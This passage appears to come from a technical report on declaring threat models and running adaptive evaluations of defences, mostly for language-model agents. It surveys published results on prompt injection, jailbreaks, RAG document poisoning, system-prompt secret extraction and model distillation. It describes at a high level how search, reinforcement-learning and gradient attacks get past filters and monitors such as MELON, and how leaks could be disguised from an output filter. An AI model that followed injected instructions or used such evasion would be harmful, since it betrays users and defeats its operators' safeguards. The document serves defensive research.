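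The next attackers kept the same problems but had up to four times as many queries. At the three weakest of the five settings, a student trained with twice as many queries as problems almost matched one trained on an undefended teacher. The same defence removes about 40% of the student's accuracy or only a few percent, depending on $Q$.

Libon and colleagues also suggest a way to choose $Q$. A legitimate user who gets a wrong answer will ask again, so an attacker should have at least as many queries as that user would need. If a defended teacher answers each problem correctly half of the time, a user needs two queries per problem on average, and $Q$ should be $2D$. A stronger defence makes the teacher less accurate, so the attacker gets a larger budget. Under this rule, the student's accuracy recovered almost completely at the stronger settings too. They interpolated these accuracies from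 the budgets they had tested. Their estimated budgets are too small because they left out problems that the teacher failed 16 times in a row.

Finally, they changed the interface to let the attacker supply the first word of the teacher's answer. Supplying one ordinary word raised the student's accuracy by about 5 points at every query budget. With the larger budgets, the student came close to its undefended accuracy at all five settings.

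The formula for $\tilde p$ shows why fixing the first word helps the attacker. Suppose the defence adds 1 to the log-probability of a harmful token. If the teacher gives its preferred token a probability of 0.55 and the harmful one 0.45, their log-probabilities differ by only 0.2, so the harmful token becomes the more probable of the two. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the difference is 4.6 and the order stays the same. Libon and colleagues found that fixing the first word made the teacher's probabilities for the following words more concentrated, so the defence changed the teacher's preferred token less often.

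Some providers let customers write the beginning of the model's answer, while Anthropic removed this option from its models with Claude Opus 4.6. A provider that read only the original test could not tell whether the result applied to its own product.

These experiments cover one defence, one data set and one student, and Libon and colleagues did not look for the strongest attack. They kept the number of problems fixed and gave no attacker access to token probabilities. An attacker who repeats a query after a wrong answer must know which answers are wrong. GSM8K comes with an answer key, but someone copying a model's legal or medical advice may not have one. A declaration should therefore specify whether the attacker has the correct answers as well as the prompts.

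They recommend that papers proposing a defence report results for several combinations of $Q$, $D$ and $P$. The budgets should be realistic for an attacker who has alternatives such as training a similar model from scratch, and the interface should match the product's. If that interface changes, the provider should test the defence again.

### The attacker's best response

Libon and colleagues chose their attackers by hand. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, derive one from a minimax problem, in which the defender minimises the most that an attacker can gain:

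$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\;\max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{rel}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\varepsilon,\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{eff}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{rel}})\le\rho.$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the undefended teacher's distribution over answers, $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ is the defended version that users see, and $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ is the mixture of answers the student effectively trains on. $v(x,y)$ is the value to the student of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, averaged here over prompts. The budget $\varepsilon$ keeps the defended teacher close to the original so it stays useful. The budget $\rho$ limits how selective the student can be. When $\rho=0$, the student trains on everything equally.

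Once the defender has released its model, the inner problem has a simple solution. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

$$\pi^*_{\text{eff}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{rel}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta\, v(x,y)},$$

where $\eta$ grows with $\rho$. Suppose two answers are equally common and have values of 1 and 0. With $\eta=2$, the student gives the first 88% of the training weight. An answer that the teacher never produces keeps a weight of zero, because the attacker can only choose among the answers received.

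In the experiments, an answer has high value if a training step on it would reduce the student's error on the task. The student recalculates the weights for each small batch during training, so it needs a way to measure that error, such as a separate set of solved problems, and this is another resource to declare.

Allouah and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling and their own defence, Product-of-Experts, which takes less compute and combines the probabilities of the teacher and a proxy student. They used the same models as Libon and colleagues and averaged their figures over three runs on GSM8K.

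| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student trained on all answers equally | Student that reweights answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 87% | 57% | 57% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% |

Reweighting made almost no difference with the undefended teacher, so it seems to recover accuracy that the defences removed rather than improve training in general. Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 5 points. It appeared to lower the student's by 23 points, but it lowered the reweighting student's by about 5. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the ordinary student scored 9% under either defence and the reweighting student scored 13%, compared with 15% for either student without a defence.

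The ranking of the two defences also changed. Antidistillation sampling looked better against the ordinary student. Product-of-Experts came out slightly ahead against the other student, but with standard errors of more than a point, that result is a tie. The effect on the teacher's generation time then matters more. Antidistillation sampling nearly triples it, while Product-of-Experts increases it by 64%.

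Allouah and colleagues call the reweighting student adaptive, but its rule doesn't refer to the defence. An attacker who had never heard of antidistillation sampling could apply it to any set of answers. Deleting repetitions doesn't require knowledge of the defence either. In this report's terms, a zero-knowledge attacker could use both methods, so the gap between 34% and 52% comes from how carefully the attacker handles the data. The description "the attacker does not know the defence" would, on its own, cover both students.

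Simple filtering recovered much less. When Allouah and colleagues discarded every answer that contained a long repetition or characters from an unexpected script, the ordinary student gained 2.6 points against antidistillation sampling. The reweighting student, trained on unfiltered answers, scored 15.7 points higher still. Libon and colleagues had gained much more by deleting only the repetitions, perhaps because this kept the sound reasoning that often comes before the nonsense. Declaring only that post-processing is allowed is therefore too vague, as is reporting a single result for it. The reweighting result is a minimum for what leaks, because an attacker who can also send new queries or rewrite answers can still reweight them.

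An evaluation also needs to limit what the defender may do. Ma and colleagues reported that their defence, which rewrites the teacher's reasoning, cut a student's accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6% while slightly improving the teacher's. Allouah and colleagues found that, in the published training data, the median explanation had shrunk from 240 words to 2. The final answers were still there, but a customer who wanted to check the reasoning would have found almost none of it. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes another defence against copying, states that its defender may add a lure to a reply or serve a decoy but may never block, slow or refuse a query.

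### Four levels of knowledge, two of them tested

Some systems look up documents and pass them to a language model, which bases its answer on them. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can plant a false answer. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop an attack in which each planted document has two parts. One part resembles the expected question, so that the search ranks the document highly, and the other states the false answer.

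TRIS checks the retrieved documents with up to three filters. The first groups them by meaning, using a different model from the one that runs the search, and keeps the largest group. The second discards documents whose opening words closely match the question. The third, which is slow and optional, asks a language model to answer the question from memory and drops documents that clearly contradict its answer.

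Bin Munir and colleagues define four levels of attacker. The success rates below are for the first two filters, with 100 questions from each data set.

| Level | What the attacker knows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the defence | Measured: 3% on Natural Questions, 14% on HotpotQA |
| 1 | How TRIS works, but not its parameters | Measured: 32% on Natural Questions, 44% on HotpotQA |
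| 2 | Also which model does the grouping | Argued only |
| 3 | Also the second filter's thresholds and the language model's own answer | Argued only |

The Level 1 attacker paraphrases the question instead of copying it. Nearly all the planted documents still reach the search results, but the second filter no longer detects them. Adding the third filter lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 32% to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

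For Level 2, Bin Munir and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to satisfy two models at once, one that ranks documents and one that groups them. Their results give this argument little support. When they replaced the grouping model with the search model, so that the attacker faced only one model, the Level 1 success rate rose from 32% to 33% on Natural Questions and from 44% to 53% on HotpotQA. Neither increase was statistically significant. The argument could still be right, since nobody ran a Level 2 attack, but Levels 2 and 3 are best treated as untested.

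The levels also leave out what the attacker knows about the search model. One Level 0 attacker used the model's gradients to write the planted documents and succeeded on 53% of Natural Questions against the same two filters. An attacker without the gradients succeeded on 3%, and one who knew how TRIS worked succeeded on 32%. A declaration therefore needs to list the attacker's knowledge of the model and of the defence separately. The natural next test is an attacker with both kinds of knowledge.

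Bin Munir and colleagues also reran a rival defence, TrustRAG, with an optional check that they had left off at first. TrustRAG then matched TRIS against Level 1 attacks to within one or two questions out of 30, and they withdrew their claim that TRIS does better against adaptive attackers.

### An attacker who retrains

In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026), an attacker tries to learn what kind of image another user's neural network is processing. The attacker and the other user run circuits on the same reconfigurable chip, and the attacker's circuit picks up small voltage changes. These reveal the Hamming weight of each pixel, which is the number of ones in its binary value. The attacker trains a network to classify images from the Hamming weights alone.

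The defence replaces every pixel value with another from a fixed table, changing its brightness by at most 30, 60 or 90 of the 256 levels. Etim and colleagues tested it against five types of attacking network, first after training on ordinary images, then after further training on defended ones. With the limit set at 90, the further training improved all five. ViT-L/16 rose from 45.5% to 56.5%, and the smallest gain was 1.8 percentage points.

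At limits of 30 and 60, two of the five networks did slightly worse after retraining. VGG-19 fell from 60.6% to 57.4% at a limit of 30. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the old network, so the figure to report is 60.6%. Etim and colleagues retrained for only three passes over the data, and a longer run might have avoided the drop. The amount of retraining is part of the attacker's compute budget and should be included in the declaration.

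The defence hurt the victim more than it hurt the attacker. At the limit of 90, the accuracy of the victim's own ViT-L/16 fell from 79.7% to 23.5%, less than half the retrained attacker's accuracy. A victim could also retrain, which would narrow the gap. Etim and colleagues call the method obfuscation and claim no security against an adaptive attacker, because the table is fixed and anyone can reconstruct it.

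They calculated these percentages in software from 50,000 images, so the attacker saw every Hamming weight exactly. On the actual chip they had tested only nine images without the defence, and none of the three low-contrast ones was readable. The chip also ran at a reduced speed with an amplified signal, and the cloud services they discuss don't yet let customers share a chip. The software test is a reasonable way to judge the defence because it gives the attacker the best possible view, but it does not measure the risk to customers today.

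### A declaration for an invented defence

Several other papers from 2026 also define the assumed attacker precisely. In *JevBreak* (2026), the attacker is someone affected by a model's decision, such as a person filing a complaint. This attacker can add text to one field of the record, must obtain a specific wrong answer chosen in advance, and pays for every query. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) states how much knowledge each attack assumes and varies the number of planted passages to measure how quickly the risk grows with effort.

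The declaration below is for an invented defence. A company sells an assistant that reads its customers' email. A filter removes any passage that looks like an instruction to the assistant. The software then puts a random string around the remaining text so that the model can tell the email apart from the customer's request. The company claims that at most 5% of attacks succeed.

| Item | Declaration |
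|---|---|
| Goal | The assistant sends a file, chosen in advance by the testers, to the attacker's address without asking the customer. Other mistakes do not count. |
| Capabilities | The attacker writes one email of up to 2,000 words, and cannot change the customer's request, the assistant's instructions or other emails. |
| Knowledge of the model | Its name, version and public documentation, but not its parameters. |
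| Knowledge of the defence | Everything, including the filter's code, parameters and training data. |
| Secrets | The random string, which the software generates anew for each request. |
| Queries | 0, 100 or 10,000 practice emails to the attacker's own account, then one email to the victim. The company reports a result for each number. |
| Compute | No limit on the attacker's own computers. |
| Feedback | In the attacker's own account, the assistant's replies and actions, but no probabilities. From the victim, only whether the file arrives. |
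| Limits on the defender | The filter alters at most 1% of legitimate emails, and the assistant still completes 95% of the tasks it could do without the defence. |
| Out of scope | Stolen passwords, a malicious customer, tampering with the model's training data, and attachments. |

The items depend on one another. An attacker who has the filter's parameters can run it on their own computer as often as they like, so the limit on practice emails restricts only what they learn about the model and the complete system. The company should base that limit on how many accounts an attacker could afford, and explain the calculation. It should also list feedback separately, because an attacker learns more from the same number of queries when each returns more information. Nasr and colleagues likewise treat access to a model's numerical scores as a separate setting.

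The random string is a legitimate secret under Kerckhoffs's principle, since the software can easily replace it. Testers still have to check that an attacker can't trick the assistant into revealing the string in time to use it.

### What counts as a break

The rule that only attacks within the stated threat model count against a defence also covers the choice of distance measure. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack that is small on a different measure from the one claimed can show that the defence has little practical use, but does not break it. Without this rule, every defence would count as broken, because an unrestricted attacker could alter the model's parameters.

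If a critic of the email assistant studies the published filter, sends 8,000 practice emails and then succeeds in 40% of attempts, the company's claim is false. It is also false if the critic gets those results by extracting the random string, because the declaration lists the string as a secret that the attacker cannot obtain by querying. If the critic needs 50,000 practice emails or hides the instruction in an attachment, the attack does not disprove the claim. Customers would still want to know about either attack, and the critic should publish it as a finding about the limits of the defence.

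The study by Libon and colleagues contains results of both kinds. Deleting repetitions requires no extra queries or changes to the interface, so that result shows that the defence has less effect on the attacker assumed in the original test than that test suggested. The results with four times as many queries, or with a chosen first word, show where the protection ends. Libon and colleagues had to infer the original assumptions from how the test was run, and a designer could dispute their reading, which a written declaration of the assumptions would prevent.

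Critics can also challenge the declaration itself. If the assistant opens attachments for real customers, excluding attachments makes the 5% figure much less useful, however carefully the company measured it. Critics can make this case from the product's interface and attackers' resources, without a successful attack. If an attack does succeed, the designers cannot add a new exclusion and say that the original claim was right. They have to test the narrower claim as a new one.

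## Language model defences tested with fixed and adaptive attacks

By 2025, most papers that proposed a defence for language models tested it against a fixed list of known jailbreaks or injections, or against a general-purpose attack with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues thought these tests were worse than those researchers had used for adversarial images ten years earlier. Their own adaptive attacks got past twelve such defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

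Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had already broken eight defences for assistants that use tools. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of short prepared cases, their adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. They also ran 16 cases from AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an assistant reads messages, bookings and bank records and acts on them for a user. The ordinary attack never got past a detector built from a language model, while an attack optimised against both the detector and the assistant got past it five times. With no defence, optimisation raised successes from one to nine. Zhan and colleagues suspect that AgentDojo was harder because its texts are nearly four times as long, which makes attack strings harder to optimise.

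### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, studied four types of defence. They posted the study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

| Type | Defence | How it works | Attacks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Search, people |
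| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search, people |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt that an algorithm has tuned to prevent harmful replies | Reinforcement learning, gradients |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Reinforcement learning |
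| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections, for use in assistants with tools | Search, people |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Search, people |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the assistant twice and compares its actions | Search, people |

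All four kinds of attack keep the best candidates from each round and use them to propose more. The gradient attack calculates which changes to the text would make the attacker's desired output more likely. This works less well on text than on images because a small change in wording can alter the reply unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues used the gradient attack only against RPO.

In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model writes an attempt, receives the reply and a score, and tries again, up to five times in a session. It runs 32 sessions for each case, and training adjusts its parameters to favour attempts that worked. This attacker also received the methods section of the paper that proposed the defence, which describes how the defence works.

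In the search attack, the attacking model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrites earlier attempts using the assistant's replies and scores from 1 to 10 from a critic model. Its parameters stay fixed. The program keeps a varied collection of the best attempts, and the attack can query the system up to 800 times per case.

The attacks needed different levels of access. The gradient attack needed the model's parameters. The reinforcement learning attack needed the target model's output probabilities, because its score for each attempt depended partly on how probable the wanted text was. The search attack could work from the model's replies, but against the filters it also received the filter's confidence score, which an outsider might not see.

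### Fixed and adaptive results side by side

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defences on AgentDojo. The table below gives attack success rates for seven of them on two models, using a subset of 80 cases. The fixed attack is a template included in the benchmark. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
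|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time, with or without a defence. Testing only this attack on this model could therefore have produced a perfect score for a defence that did nothing. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases on the undefended model, so GPT-5 Mini's resistance to the fixed attack's template did not extend to injections in general.

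The eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, is a retrained version of Llama-3.3 70B, so it can be compared directly with the original model. Retraining cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the search attack's only from 100% to 96%. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported 2% on the fixed attacks. When Spotlighting, a prompting defence, was added to MetaSecAlign, the fixed attack succeeded in 1% of cases and the search attack in 99%. MetaSecAlign alone already stopped 95% of the fixed attacks, so little of the protection against them came from Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly affected even the fixed attack's success rate.

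PIGuard held up best, though the search attack still succeeded 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 49% and 64% of the time on the other three models. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their remaining robustness if tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Small differences between rows mean little because search results vary a lot between runs and each case was run only once. On GPT-5 Mini, the attack even did better against Protect AI than against no defence. The comparison leaves out some Protect AI cases because the filter deleted the data the attacker wanted to steal, wrongly classifying it as an attack.

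The other four defences did no better on their own benchmarks. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. The gradient attack succeeded in 96% of cases against RPO. The reinforcement learning attack also succeeded every time against StruQ. In Data Sentinel's test, the attacker must pass the secret-key check and switch the model to a different task. The attacker got the model to do the wrong task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as without a defence.

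An automated attacker can also raise its score without achieving its goal. Against StruQ, it learned to repeat a phrase many times, which makes a model likely to echo it but is weak evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

They warn against using their figures to rank defences, because they used each original paper's benchmark, so the tasks differ, and chose the attack they expected to work best in each case. Their attackers also had ample computing power, although the search attack usually needed few queries on AgentDojo. When it succeeded there, the median number of queries ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence.

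### How much knowing the defence adds

Nasr and colleagues tested MELON with and without telling the attacker about it. MELON runs the assistant normally and records its actions. It then runs the assistant again on the same documents, but replaces the user's request with a request to summarise them. If the assistant takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the documents rather than the user's request, so MELON raises an alarm.

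On Llama-3.3 70B, the fixed template succeeded in 23% of cases. A search attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded in 76%, because some of its injections happened to work only in the normal run. Given the MELON paper and code, the attacker soon wrote injections that took effect only when the assistant was not summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

Both the 23% and the 76% are zero-knowledge results, because the attacker did not know that MELON existed in either test. The difference of 53 percentage points comes from being able to try again and learn from the replies. Knowledge of the defence then added 19 points. A paper that reported only the 23% as a zero-knowledge result would be accurate, but would greatly understate what an uninformed attacker can do.

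The 19 points do not measure how much knowledge of a defence helps attackers in general. An attacker with only one attempt might gain much more from reading the MELON paper, because here the search had already found many of the injections the paper would have suggested. Knowledge also had little room to help, because the same search succeeded in every case on the undefended model.

### People against a search program

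Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of the 40 challenges combined an AgentDojo task with a model and, in many cases, a defence. Participants wrote an injection, watched the assistant's reasoning and actions, and could then revise it. Shorter injections earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep improving their attacks after succeeding. Together they beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

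The search attack and the contest participants both tried 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search attack succeeded on 69% of them with up to 800 queries each, while the participants collectively succeeded on all 29. The comparison favours the participants, because a single success by any of several hundred people counted, whereas the search attack had one run at each combination. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack. The contest is therefore better evidence for using many different attackers than for the skill of any one person.

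The participants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, so they were zero-knowledge attackers, though they had good feedback. Knowing the defence might have let them succeed faster. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers the details of every defence in the system.

In one of the contest's challenges on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 44% with it. These rates depend on who entered and how often, so the difference does not show that Spotlighting made the model weaker. Nasr and colleagues note that beginners or people sending the same text repeatedly can dominate such averages.

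### Adaptive tests that others can repeat

The designer of a new defence cannot easily repeat the study, because contests are expensive and choosing an attack for each defence takes expert judgement. Several benchmarks from 2026 automate part of the work.

In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences on 13 data sets covering question answering, summarising and code completion. The attacker tries to make the target model insert a phishing link or an advertisement, or falsely tell the user that access has expired or the system has failed. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, serves as both attacker and target.

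The attacking model first rewrites the malicious request in ten styles, with $N$ versions of each, and tries them all. If none works, it takes one version in each style and revises it for up to $K$ rounds. It makes the text less conspicuous if the defence caught it, and more forceful if the target model ignored it. Each revision takes two queries, so the attack uses at most $10N + 20K$ queries per case. The attacker uses the system's responses and does not need to know how the defence works.

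The table below compares this attack with two fixed ones, one that states the malicious request plainly and one that adds several well-known tricks. The figures are averages over the 13 data sets.

| Defence | Plain request | Known tricks | Adaptive attack | Task score without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 72% | 99% | 74% |
| PISanitizer | 11% | 4% | 86% | 74% |
| SecAlign++ | 4% | 7% | 21% | 58% |
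| DataFilter | 37% | 22% | 58% | 63% |
| PromptArmor | 50% | 58% | 92% | 74% |
| DataSentinel | 26% | 12% | 45% | 55% |
| PromptGuard | 30% | 25% | 92% | 66% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 0% | 1% | 15% |
| PIGuard | 27% | 22% | 79% | 72% |

PISanitizer looks like the best choice against the known tricks because it stops nearly all of them without lowering the task score, but the adaptive attack succeeds against it 86% of the time. Plain requests, which are a weaker attack than the tricks on the undefended model, get past PISanitizer more often than the tricks do. This early hint of the problem suggests that the defence partly relies on recognising the tricks.

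SecAlign++, which retrains the model, kept the adaptive attack's success rate to 21%, but its task score fell from 74% to 58%. The attack's success rate ranged from 2% on questions about long documents to 44% on summaries of news stories. Attention Tracker stopped almost every attack but flagged so much harmless text that the assistant was nearly useless.

Some of these defences had performed very well on older, fixed benchmarks. On one of these, SEP, PIGuard and PromptGuard let no attacks through, and PISanitizer let through 3%. In the main experiment, a language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. Geng and colleagues checked 100 of its judgements and found 98 correct.

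### A small budget and very little feedback

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who sees much less. This attacker plants a text, such as a hotel review, that assistants will read while working for different users. The attacker does not know what the users asked for or which defence is in place, if any, and learns only how many times the injection succeeded. If the aim is to redirect payments, for instance, the attacker can count the payments that arrive.

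The benchmark starts with injections from earlier attacks and ranks them by this count. Gemini 3.1 Pro uses the ranking to guess what type of defence might explain it, then writes a new injection. It repeats this six times for each attack goal and location, testing each new injection on all the user requests that lead the assistant to read the text. It has general information about the main types of defence, but none about the one it is attacking.

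Even so, the defences often did much worse than against AgentDojo's fixed template. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%. The attacker did not know the defence and had only six attempts to improve the attack, so a better-equipped attacker could achieve at least these rates.

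AutoDojo sometimes succeeded less often than the fixed template, especially against weak defences. Ma and colleagues require its final injection to differ from all its starting injections, so the higher of the two success rates is the one to use.

The attack's success also depended on how much the user's request specified. Ma and colleagues separated requests that specify everything, such as changing an address to one given in the message, from requests that leave the action open, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded on 17.3% of the fully specified requests and 54.2% of the open ones. PIGuard looks for text that resembles an instruction to the assistant, but when the user has asked the assistant to follow a list, a malicious entry can look like any other item.

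Geng and colleagues found a similar limit when the attacker wanted the model to answer the user's question falsely. The planted text then needs only a false statement, not an instruction, so filters that look for instructions cannot be expected to catch it. The attack succeeded 81% of the time both with no defence and with PIGuard, and 58% of the time with SecAlign++.

### What changes over repeated attempts

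In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how success grows as the attacker keeps trying. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or grading a scientific paper. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models five times per scenario, making 945 contests. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and keeps a record of earlier rounds, while the defending model has no memory of them.

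In the first round, attacks succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues published for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0%, which the later version of the paper revised.)

More attempts produce more successes even if the attacker learns nothing. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be

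$$1-(1-0.01)^{15} \approx 14\%.$$

This is close to the 16.8% for Gemini, so the rise alone does not show that the attacker adapted. Jain and colleagues tested for adaptation directly on three scenarios, comparing attackers with the same limit of 15 attempts. An attacker who could see earlier attempts and replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while one without that history succeeded in none of 36.

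The benchmark's design makes the contrast between early and late rounds larger than it might be elsewhere, because Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios during development partly so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. The low first-round success rate therefore depends on the chosen tasks as well as the models, and would not necessarily hold for injections in general.

They also tested a simple defence, one paragraph telling the model to trust the main task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, it cut successful attacks from 110 to 70 out of 270. It stopped every attack in two scenarios where the attacker falsely claimed authority, but the number of stolen passwords stayed at 18 out of 45. An average over the six scenarios would hide that the paragraph did not reduce password theft.

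Letting the defending model remember earlier rounds helped more, reducing the attack success rate from 57% to 31% in another experiment. When Jain and colleagues rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a target with a memory, the rate fell further, to 15%. The tailored attack was evidently weaker than the general one, so the defence should be judged by the 31% rate.

The successful attacks also show why fixed test sets go out of date. Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful sequences of inputs and replayed each three times on each model. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the model they came from, but in only 12% on the other two. A fixed test built from successes against one model would therefore miss most of the attacks that an adaptive attacker could find against another.

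### An output filter that leaked nothing

Some defences withstood attack in these studies or in others from the same year. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* uses a chatbot whose hidden instructions contain three secrets, including a database access code, and an attacker that tries to extract them. The attacker sends ten messages per round, based on its most successful earlier messages, patterns in the replies and untried strategies. Gemini 2.5 Pro serves as both chatbot and attacker, with its safety filters off.

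After 25 rounds, most of the defences seemed strong. With more time, the attacker extracted all the secrets or nearly all of the prompt from each of the five defences, other than the output filter, that the researchers tested individually. Screening the user's messages failed in round 39, telling the model never to reveal secrets in round 49, marking the user's text with tags in round 84, telling the model to give its own instructions priority in round 247, and placing security rules at both ends of the prompt in round 277. In most cases the attacker made little visible progress before a sudden breakthrough, so a short test could not have predicted when a defence would fail.

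The output filter is ordinary program code that blocks any reply that shares a piece of text with the hidden instructions. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The filter was tested in three runs on its own and three with the other defences, with 5,000 attacks per run, so the 15,000 seems to apply to each arrangement separately.

The result covers only leaks that reproduce the secret letter for letter, because the test counted nothing else as a leak, and those are exactly what the filter blocks. If the model spelled the secret out with gaps, encoded it or described it, the reply would get past the filter and the test would still record no leak. The paper acknowledges this weakness. The attacker's search used the same score to choose its next messages, so it was not rewarded for finding disguised leaks. A person who knew how the filter worked would probably try for those first.

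The filter therefore prevented exact copies of the secrets from reaching a black-box attacker who could send up to 5,000 messages per run and had no reason to look for other kinds of leak. The experiment does not show that the filter keeps the secrets confidential. It also gives no false alarm rate, which matters because the filter blocks any reply that shares text with the instructions.

Another run combined all the defences except the filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, and the highest score was 0.10. A single secret would have scored 0.30, so the leaks contained only the chatbot's name or phrases from its instructions. In that run, the combined defences protected the secrets as well as the filter had, although each had failed when used alone. The researchers, most of whom work for a company that sells security testing for AI systems, recommend the filter and treat the combination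 as a way to limit damage. They also recommend keeping passwords out of the model's instructions, which is safer than either defence because the model then has no passwords to reveal.

### Limits on what an assistant can do

Other defences, such as CaMeL and Progent, restrict the assistant's actions from outside the model. CaMeL has the assistant plan its actions before it reads untrusted text, and tracks where data comes from, while Progent derives its rules from the user's request. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their tests because attacks could not succeed in most of the cases they chose. For example, if the plan for answering a question about a calendar has no step for sending email, text in the calendar cannot add one. Nasr and colleagues point out that fixing the plan first also limits the assistant to tasks it can plan in advance.

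AutoDojo did include these systems, and they held up better than the filters. Its attack succeeded in 7.7% of cases against Progent on GPT-4o-mini. Progent avoided the sharp increase in successful attacks on open requests, as did DRIFT, which limits actions to a planned sequence, and ROPE, which checks where the details of an action came from. Against these three, the attack succeeded in at most 11% of cases for any type of request on the models in the main comparison. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest loss of ordinary performance on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE reduced ordinary performance by at most 7 percentage points, while DRIFT reduced it by 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Several of AutoDojo's researchers also designed ROPE, so an independent test of ROPE would be useful.

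*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* warns that designers had tested such systems mostly on fixed sets of attacks. The filters and prompting defences had also gained their reputations against fixed attacks before Nasr and colleagues attacked them. Progent was a partial exception, since its designers had tried adaptive attacks on the language model that updates its rules.

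The paper then tests Progent on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that Progent's designers had not used. Averaged over three runs, Progent cut the success rate of the fixed attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written by hand to get around Progent succeeded in only 2.6% of cases. The figure to report is 4.2%, because the 2.6% mainly shows that this adaptive attack was weak. The paper calls this result one small data point, from a single attack template on a weak model, and leaves open whether an attack optimised with gradients would do better.

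In these tests, Progent prevented most of the unauthorised actions attackers wanted, such as sending a message or payment the user had not requested. It did so against AutoDojo's attacker, who had feedback but did not know about Progent, and against an attacker who knew about it but tried only one template. Unlike Nasr and colleagues' test of MELON, neither test combined detailed knowledge of the rules with a long search.

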